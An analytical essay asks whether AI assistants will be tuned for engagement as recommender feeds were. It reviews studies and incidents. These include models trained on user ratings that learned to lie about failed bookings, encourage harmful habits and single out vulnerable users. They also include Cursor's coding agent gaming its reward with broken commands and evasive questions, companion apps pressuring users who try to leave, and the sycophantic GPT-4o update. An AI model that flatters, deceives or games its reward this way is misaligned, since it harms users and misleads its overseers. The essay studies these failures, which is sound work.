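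Ads in ChatGPT now mix material supplied by advertisers with generated material. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* that OpenAI has begun making automatic "creative enhancements" to ads unless advertisers opt out. A system that altered ads and kept the alterations with the most clicks could come to favor content such as toenail fungus because it attracts clicks, even if no advertiser had supplied it. The new default does not show that OpenAI selects changes this way, but it gives software some of the work that advertisers used to do.

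Assistants that search the web also combine selection with generation, by choosing pages and then writing an answer based on them. Gaps in supply matter again, because an assistant that relies on published reviews of a new drill has little to draw on until somebody writes one. Publishers also have a reason to write whatever the assistant is likely to choose. Search Engine Journal, the trade publication Southern writes for, already promotes webinars and guides on "AI search visibility". Publishers are evidently interested in being cited by assistants, though that doesn't show that the advice works.

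A creator who wins attention on a recommender's feed usually raises the platform's engagement too, so the creator's and platform's interests roughly align. A firm that writes pages for assistants to cite may instead want to sell a drill, and gains nothing if the user keeps chatting. Its efforts could distort the assistant's answers without raising any measure that the developer tracks. That distortion would be a reason to distrust the answers, but it would not be emergent optimization by the assistant.

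### One developer in place of many creators

An assistant generates its own content, so it has no creators, but this reduces the pressure towards engagement only if nothing replaces them. On a feed ranked by engagement, thousands of creators look for whatever gets a reaction, whether or not the platform wants them to. With an assistant, there may be nobody looking unless the developer rewards such reactions. A developer that does reward them can search faster than creators could, fit text to each user, and directly use what it knows about its users, which creators have to guess.

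A single developer can also fix some faults more quickly. In July 2026 Meta introduced a feature that let people use public Instagram posts to generate AI content, then withdrew it within days after privacy complaints, according to MacRumors' *Meta Pulls AI Image Feature From Instagram Days After Launch* (2026). A platform that wants thousands of creators to stop doing something has to find their posts or change what it rewards, and then wait for them to adapt.

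The public could see what was wrong with Meta's feature, but people are much worse at noticing false statements in a fluent conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The researchers conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on those who build and deploy it than on its audience. Yet even developers who control the generator can't always control what it produces. OpenAI tried to stop Sora's users from making videos of public figures who had not consented, but users easily got round the restrictions.

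A single source also changes how faults spread. Suppose 1,000 creators with equal audiences each have an independent 1% chance of picking up some misleading habit. About ten of them will, give or take three, so roughly 1% of the audience encounters it. If one assistant with the same 1% chance serves that whole audience, there is a 99% chance that nobody encounters the habit and a 1% chance that everybody does. Average exposure is the same, but users of a faulty assistant have no better source to compare it with. Creators who all learn from one ranking are not fully independent, so the real difference is smaller. A developer can reduce it further by releasing a new version to a few users first, provided the developer measures something that the fault would change.

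## Clicks and viewing time compared with ratings, instructions and task results

Assistants seem to learn from better evidence of what people want than recommenders do, which is one reason to doubt the recommender precedent. Recommenders rely mainly on implicit feedback, which companies infer from behaviour such as a click, a further message or a return visit. Assistants rely mainly on explicit feedback, which people state in a rating, a survey answer or a written correction. Asking raters which of two answers is better doesn't measure whether they find it hard to stop reading. But companies use both kinds of feedback for both kinds of system, and a system can get positive feedback of either kind without helping anyone.

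### Surveys for feeds, acceptance rates for assistants

Recommenders have used stated judgements for years. Facebook trained its model of posts that were "bad for the world" on surveys, and platforms offer buttons such as "See less often". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, report that people rarely use such controls and that the controls often have little effect. Their own system lets people write what they want in ordinary language, for example that they would like respectful posts from a different perspective. It adds a term to the usual formula:

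score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the written request)

Asking a language model about every item for every request would take too much compute, so the researchers had one judge 220,000 simulated cases in advance. They then trained a second model, which uses much less compute, to imitate those judgements.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system for eight minutes and spent another eight with only genre and decade filters. On seven-point scales, they rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 with written requests and 3.2 without, and their satisfaction with the films at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that written requests did not reduce engagement. But pressing an "Interested" button is close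 to stating a judgement, and such a short test gives little evidence about months of viewing time. Platforms usually choose weights such as w through A/B tests, so a company that judges those tests by viewing time might give written requests very little weight.

Users tell assistants what they want in almost every message. An instruction such as "Keep it short" affects the next reply, but it affects training only if the developer scores replies by whether they followed it. Developers sometimes score user behaviour instead. The *SAGE* loop, for instance, keeps the chatbot instructions that bring the most users back the next day.

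Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains on whether programmers accept its suggestions by pressing the Tab key. The software has to infer from this behavior what programmers think of the code. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. This rule records a rejection even when a programmer studies a suggestion for eleven seconds and then decides to use it.

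### Longer sessions and unhappier users

Users' behaviour can mislead even a company that only wants them to be happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

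Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 carries her straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 has had enough with probability 1 − q after each item, and later items are worth nothing to it. If v is the average value of an item she still wants and W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere, then for a user who chooses to visit:

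expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she consumed after she had had enough. In the table, v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Version of the platform | Items she wanted | Items past that point | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
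| More worthwhile content | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting content | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more tempting content | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

An A/B test that measures session length cannot distinguish the second version from the third, although one makes the user better off than the original and the other makes her worse off. The fourth would produce the longest sessions if she came, but her system 2 foresees the loss, so she stays away. As temptation rises, sessions lengthen to 15 items and then visits stop. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

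The model keeps the user's tastes fixed, so it supports the narrower claim that recommenders exploit reactions people already have. Even a well-meaning platform would need evidence besides behaviour, such as a small survey, to find out whether people consume its content on impulse, like crisps, or because they value it, like salad.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to users who try to retrain the algorithm. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 determines for how long. Suppose one item is tempting and holds the user for a long time, while another is better for her but holds her more briefly. An algorithm that maximises engagement will offer the tempting one. She can discourage it by refusing, but then she gives up whatever the tempting item was worth to her. If other users' behaviour keeps pushing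 the algorithm towards the tempting item, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead by more than this number of interactions:

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the items are worth 3 and 2.7 to her, she has to look ahead more than ten interactions. A less patient user accepts the tempting item every time, so nothing leads the algorithm to stop offering it.

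Letting a user signal that she isn't interested reduces the burden on her, even if signaling takes a little effort. If the tempting item holds her attention twice as long as the better one, and the effort of an extra click is set at 0.1, the threshold in this example drops from 10 interactions to about 5.8.

Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. When a chatbot charges for each call, a student may benefit from a long conversation while an engineer wants one quick answer. A therapy chatbot may prolong conversations by validating everything the user feels, even if that delays her progress. These are untested illustrations, and the model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Still, the model suggests that assistants have an advantage because users can type "just give me the answer." Doing so takes little effort and sends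 a clear signal of the kind that helps in the model, provided the developer rewards the assistant for responding to it.

### Approval as a target

Asking people for their opinion avoids the problem with the crisps, but it creates another. Shirali notes that developers often infer what people value with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(person prefers answer A to answer B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

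where r is the reward assigned to each answer. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one also compliments the user, and raters prefer it 60% of the time. The formula then gives the compliment an extra reward of about 0.41. Under the penalty for drift described earlier, with β at 0.2, training on that reward would increase such compliments from 1% of replies to about 7%. Nothing in the formula records why the raters preferred the answer, so a pleasant falsehood and a useful fact can earn the same reward.

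There is evidence that people prefer agreement even when it is bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the writer, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The tests ran in 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

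Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Their 2025 preprint reports that people who talked to the agreeing version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

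The comparison lacks a neutral assistant. One version told people they were right and the other told them they were wrong, so the gap may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. An assistant that asked about the other person's view without passing judgement might have scored as well as the flattering version. The researchers also asked people what they would do but didn't measure whether they came back, so the data don't fully support their claim that sycophancy "drives engagement".

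Even so, the result undermines the idea that explicit feedback will reveal what implicit feedback misses. Participants rated the agreeing version higher and were more inclined to use it again. Surveys about fairness might not have helped either, because the two groups were about equally likely to describe the assistant as objective.

### Training on simulated users

Cheng and colleagues measured what people reward but did not train a model on those rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did train on feedback, using simulated users, before OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Companies have good reason to want user ratings, because the data are free and plentiful, they let a company personalise its assistant, and satisfied users tend to use the product more.

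The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the improved model then talked to the next batch. Four kinds of conversation each gave the model an opportunity to earn approval by harmful means:

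- Users asked for support with a destructive habit and liked replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.
- Users wanted to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool always failed, out of their sight. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and were in a better mood afterwards if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
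- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

Most of this behaviour was rare in the original model and appeared within a few rounds of training. It did not depend on long-term planning, since the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers trained over as many as ten turns, the process was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. Russell's mechanism requires a system that gains from changing people over time, but here the approval came almost at once.

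In the conversations about destructive habits, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward encouragement. When the share was only 2%, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice. The background notes for the 2% implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting persisted when the notes left that out, so the model could use other cues. Such behaviour is hard to catch by sampling, because someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

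Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead discouraged the user more gently, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

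The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment cannot show how often real people reward such replies. Williams and colleagues concede that one of the four setups, the advice about trying something harmful, is unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since only a few people need to give such feedback. That is a fair argument that the problem could arise, but the size of the problem would still depend on how many such people there are and how clearly they reveal themselves. The researchers also assigned approval as a goal, so the experiment supports only the weaker version of the recommender precedent.

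The experiment also shows why it matters who gives the rating. Paid annotators can be fooled too, and Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people checking their answers. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals her worries, opinions and habits as she talks. If her own ratings supply the reward, the model can tailor its tricks to her, much as a recommender tailors a feed to a viewer's history.

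### Whether the code was any good

Task results are a third kind of signal. Automated tests check whether code works without using the programmer's reaction, though her reaction also depends partly on whether the code works. Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of training on live use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the model that suggests code as people type, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours. According to the post, most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid ratings and release a new model every few months.

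To illustrate the reward, Jain gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The real reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things. Without some such adjustment, the model might do well by offering nothing but closing brackets.

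The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement therefore came from interrupting people less. The penalty made this possible, because a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance exceeds the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the gain. Cutting the penalty to 0.05 would lower the threshold to about 6%, and removing it would make every suggestion worth showing. Facebook's 2018 formula, in the form Narayanan gives, added points for reactions and deducted none for posts that people ignored.

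Cursor later used live feedback to train Composer, its coding agent. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's results, Cursor produced a new version every five hours, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages showing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. Keeping an edit is still behaviour, but it is better evidence than a click because a programmer who finds a bug an hour later will probably remove the code.

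In March 2026 Cursor reported that Composer had also learned to cheat, by issuing broken commands to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid command, so these examples could not earn a negative reward. The suggestion model could also avoid a penalty, by showing nothing and scoring zero, but its engineers had intended that, and it spared the programmer a distraction. Composer's loophole was unintended and left the programmer with a failed task. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

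The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Daily Dose of Data Science, a machine learning newsletter, reports that this lowered the rate at which the agent edited code and that Cursor changed the reward in response. This case is harder to classify than the broken commands because a programmer often needs a clarifying question and can't easily tell a useful one from an evasive one. But the agent gained by avoiding the work, and it would have received no extra reward for changing the programmer's mind about anything.

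According to the newsletter, Cursor argues that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for exploits but makes them more likely to be caught. That is plausible for code, where a user is waiting for the edit and notices when it doesn't arrive. Relying on users to notice would not have helped in Williams and colleagues' simulation, because the harmed users were satisfied.

Some of Cursor's training did not rely on live users. For a later model, Composer 2.5, the company created tasks by removing a feature from a working program, asking the model to rebuild it, and using the program's existing tests to grade the result. Cursor reports that creating such tasks at scale led to unexpected reward hacking, which other developers have also found with long coding tasks.

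### Which signals reward influence

A training signal rewards a system for influencing the user if the score depends on her reaction and the system can change that reaction without serving her better. It rewards gaming the task if the score comes from a check that the system can pass or avoid without doing the work.

| Signal | What can earn it without helping | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Session length or return visits | Temptation, flattery, delay | Influencing the user |
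| Ratings from users | Flattery or concealment fitted to one person | Influencing the user |
| Ratings from paid annotators | Whatever pleases or misleads annotators in general | Influencing the rater |
| Accepted suggestions and surviving edits | Easy suggestions, avoiding hard tasks | Gaming the task |
| Automated tests | Exploiting the tests | Gaming the task |

Whether feedback is implicit or explicit therefore doesn't determine whether it is safe to train on. A user's thumbs-up is explicit but rewards an assistant for managing the user's feelings, while a code edit still in place after a week is an implicit signal that mostly depends on whether the code works. An assistant trained only on paid ratings and automated tests faces less pressure to influence its users than a recommender trained on clicks, but adding users' own ratings or return visits to the training signal restores that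 pressure.

Combining signals helps only if the same trick doesn't raise all of them. For example, automated tests can expose a faulty program that looks correct to a rater, but counting return visits probably wouldn't expose an assistant that gets high ratings by flattering users.

Developers could also wait before asking for ratings, so that users have time to discover concealed failures. A user who rates her flight booking at the end of the chat may praise an assistant that lied about it, but she won't do so after she has been to the airport. However, waiting also gives the assistant more time to influence her rating. In simulations of recommenders by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, rewarding results over a longer period produced the largest shifts in what users wanted. A delayed rating is therefore safer for a flight booking, which the user can check against what happened, than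 for months of personal advice, which may have changed the standards by which she judges it.

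## Chatbots tuned by the recommender method

Several companies have tuned chatbots on their users' behaviour, much as platforms tune feeds. These cases come closer to a direct test of the recommender precedent than simulations do, because the companies compared versions in live trials with real users. Most of the chatbots are companions for friendship, role-play or entertainment, but two cases involve general assistants.

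### Chai's longer conversations

An early example is Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that wrote four candidate replies to each message and showed the user the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model was trained on the app's own logs, so Chai did not need paid raters. The method made conversations up to 70% longer.

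In a 30-day trial on new users, Chai compared three reward models with having none:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. This fits the crisps-and-salad model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which sessions can grow longer without becoming more worthwhile. Asking for a different reply is a kind of complaint, so a chatbot that gets fewer such requests is probably giving people more of what they want.

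Irvine and colleagues measured use and star ratings but not whether people were better off. Their paper still has placeholders where some figures belong, and the language model they used was tiny by later standards.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta has published a much fuller account of this kind of tuning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from the general-purpose model Llama 3.1, built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, and deployed eight more by the following spring.

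The team's stated goal was to raise engagement, which it measured in two ways:

- Breadth is the share of days on which a user engaged with the product, averaged over everyone in the group.
- Depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who engaged at all.

Breadth or depth alone can mislead. Suppose a group has three users. Over a week, the first chats every day and sends 90 messages, the second sends 10 on a single day, and the third never opens the app. Breadth is (7/7 + 1/7 + 0)/3, or about 38%, and depth is 100/2, or 50 messages. If the third user instead sends five messages on one day, breadth rises to about 43% but depth falls to 35, although nobody has used the app less.

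Meta needed a proxy for a week's use during training, so it built a reward model from trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. It used the reward model to select good replies as training examples, then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores. It then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. Meta used people's conversations with the new version as material for the next round.

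The reward model was a rough stand-in. At the end of 2024, it agreed with annotators on about 65% of comparisons from live chats, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The table shows each deployed version's results, with 95% margins of error. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's, so 50% means no change. Meta calculated it on prompts from real users and on prompts from internal testers.

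| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
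| V14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In Nie and colleagues' own figures, only V10, V11, V13 and V14 clearly gained on both measures, although the researchers count seven of the eight versions as gains on both. V8's breadth fell slightly, within the margin of error. Some of the improvement came from new features. V9 let people ask for pictures, and V10 began sending them unasked when the model judged that they would enrich the conversation. A week is also too short to show whether people kept chatting more once the novelty wore off.

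V12 is the most instructive failure. The reward model scored its replies to users higher than those of any other version, but people who received it sent less. Reinforcement learning had pushed V12 towards replies that the reward model scored highly but could not judge reliably. The team now tries to keep win rates below 65%. The evidence for that threshold is weak, since V11 and V14 exceeded it on users' prompts and did very well. V12 stands out more for the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 percentage points, compared with 11 for V14.

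Meta noticed the problem because engagement fell. V12 had exploited errors in the reward model without increasing user engagement. A version that exploited users' weaknesses would have raised engagement and passed the same test.

### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

Meta also built models to predict what users themselves would do, such as reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Recommenders rank posts by similar predictions, but Nie and colleagues decided that these models were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning because a chatbot could too easily exploit them.

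People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattering farewells. People also tended to give a thumbs-up after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, so the model learned to favour long answers over useful questions. Reaction rates differed between romantic role-play and image requests, so the model could predict well from the kind of chat instead of the quality of the reply. It also gave too much weight to how pleased the user already was.

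The team kept these models out of reinforcement learning and used two of them, the ones for continued conversation and thumbs-up, only to help choose training examples. This weakens the pressure to please users, but some remains because the chatbot still learns from the chosen examples.

### Training on single replies, testing over a week

Meta's reinforcement learning treated the conversation so far as fixed and adjusted only the next reply. It gave the model no credit for anything the user did later. But the A/B tests measured use over a week, so, as in the two-step example, the outer loop could have selected versions for effects that training did not account for.

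There is little sign that Meta's tests found many of the improvements. If the versions had been random variations, about half should have done worse in the tests. Most did better, so the annotators and reward models had probably found the improvements before testing began. Like Chai, Meta chose engagement as its goal, so the case supports at most the weaker version of the recommender precedent.

The outer loop shaped the training method itself. In one test, training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%. In another, a different reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%, and Meta adopted it. The choice of training method affects every later version, and the engineers who make it may know only that people used the product more.

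Some changes in the chatbot's behaviour had nothing to do with the reward. In one experiment, the researchers deleted emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis could not increase the chatbot's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages. Without that experiment, an observer might easily have mistaken the added emojis for a way to increase engagement.

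Much of the real increase in engagement may have come from better service. Between V2 and V8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which gave people who wanted a consistent character a good reason to come back. The model also lectured people less and refused fewer harmless requests.

But Meta reported no measure of users' welfare. Its "positive sentiment" score, which rose from 47% to 63% between V1 and V8, measures the chatbot's replies, not users' moods. The safety checks cover harmful content but not dependence or lost sleep. V13's 19.4% increase in engagement depth could therefore come from conversations that were good for users or from ones that were bad for them. Meta already had randomly assigned groups, so a short survey of both would have provided some evidence.

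### Companion apps and goodbyes

When a user says goodbye, respecting her wish to leave conflicts with prolonging the session. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They made the user feel guilty, hinted at something still to say or, in role-play, grabbed the user's arm. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, never used emotional pressure.

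The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and they randomly assigned the chatbot's reply. After a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they averaged 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The averages for the other four tactics ranged from 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

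Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of the conversations that continued after emotional pressure, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. The tactics may therefore resemble Facebook's extra notifications, which looked good only in short tests.

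De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the apps' makers designed this behaviour to keep people using them, since more use brings in more money. The audit cannot show whether the makers designed it, tuning produced it or the models learned it from fiction. The researchers spoke to randomly chosen popular characters on three apps, and Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters. Some creators may have written clingy lovers, and users may have made those characters popular, much as audiences reward certain posts on a feed.

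Chai, which had published its engagement tuning in 2023, had the lowest rate of clinging among the five apps. This is weak evidence that such tuning doesn't always produce clinging, because the app may have changed a great deal in two years.

### Hearts for Meta AI

Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, learned the opposite habit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it partly to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply. They cite recommender systems as an inspiration. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

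Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. A reward model learned to predict which replies would get one, and Meta combined its score with a helpfulness score from a separate reward model and a safety score. The researchers compared three versions, each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
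| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both tuned versions learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes replied "bye" turn after turn while the user kept writing.

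But these farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. Per 100,000 replies, the most heavily tuned version earned about 28 more hearts and said "bye" in about 2,080 more replies. If replies with "bye" still earned hearts at twice the average rate, the extra farewells accounted for only about two of the 28. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer, more cheerful tone, which is harder to notice than a misplaced goodbye.

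Meta AI learned to end conversations early because its reward counted hearts, which came at the end of conversations. The recommender precedent would predict the opposite, an assistant that keeps users talking. Meta had chosen hearts as a sign that users would return, but an assistant that ends conversations early may well give them less reason to. Han and colleagues report hearts from the live test, but not return visits.

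### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's better-known case involved flattery. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data.

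Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply loses one point on the main signal and each of two changes adds back 0.6. With either change alone, the reply still loses 0.4 points overall, so testing that change would reveal no problem. With both, it gains 0.2.

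The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the favourable user data. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a programmer's commentary on the post, Willison (2025) considers the decision to put those results ahead of the testers' judgement the biggest mistake.

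OpenAI said in its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Doing so might catch flattery that people soon tire of, but not necessarily flattery that changes what they want.

Neither post says whether the update brought people back more often. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that it did. Several candidate versions reached the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important metric at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep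 conversations going and to validate the user.

HH is the closest of these cases to emergent optimization. OpenAI's account of the training mentions approval of replies but not return visits. The outer loop measured return visits, and the winning version flattered people in a way that nobody had specified. But there is no proof that the flattery brought them back, because HH also differed from its predecessor in other ways, and neither OpenAI nor the *Times* describes a test that separates the effect of flattery from the effects of the other changes. A single choice among a handful of candidates is also too little evidence to establish a reliable pattern.

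Users quickly noticed the flattery that the A/B test had not detected, because they could read the replies and share them. One reply told a user that his mocking idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an older version on Monday.

But that older version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. People corrected the blatant flattery within days, but the milder form persisted, and a less flattering default, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

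The evidence of harm from this period is serious but hard to interpret. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, because people already in distress may turn to it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It is unclear whether heavy use made them unhappy or unhappiness led them to use ChatGPT more.

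Experts told the *Times* that GPT-5 was safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target gives OpenAI a reason to favour warmer versions again.

### Companions and general assistants

De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps instead of general assistants such as ChatGPT because companion apps openly sell an emotional relationship. Long conversations are the product these apps offer, but when someone asks a general assistant how to reset a router, a long conversation usually means the first answer didn't work.

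Tuning for engagement also seems to make a model worse at tasks. Meta's V7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult math problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on, although later versions recovered nearly half the loss. Meta AI's helpfulness score fell as it received more hearts. A developer whose customers want working code would have reason to notice such losses and reject any version that showed them.

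Many people treat general assistants as companions, which blurs the distinction between these assistants and companion apps. Hearts for Meta AI rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Evidence from companion apps is a reasonable guide to what tuning on users' reactions could do in those conversations, but a poor one for coding or research.

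However, one model usually handles both kinds of conversation. Users of Meta AI gave hearts mainly in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, but training on those hearts also changed how the assistant answered unclear messages and greetings. One tuned version replied to a user's hello by saying how nice it had been to chat. An assistant tuned on the reactions of people who want company may respond to everyone else in the same way.

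## Advertising compared with subscriptions and usage fees

Social media platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising. For Meta, the share is about 98%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic started out by charging monthly fees and billing businesses for usage. Critics of the recommender precedent can argue that companies funded this way have little reason to hold users' attention. One way to test this argument is to calculate how much money the company gains or loses from an extra message.

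### What one more message is worth

Every reply uses computing power, which the company has to pay for. What the company gets in return depends on how it charges:

- Advertising: value = P(reply carries an ad) × expected payment for the ad − computing cost
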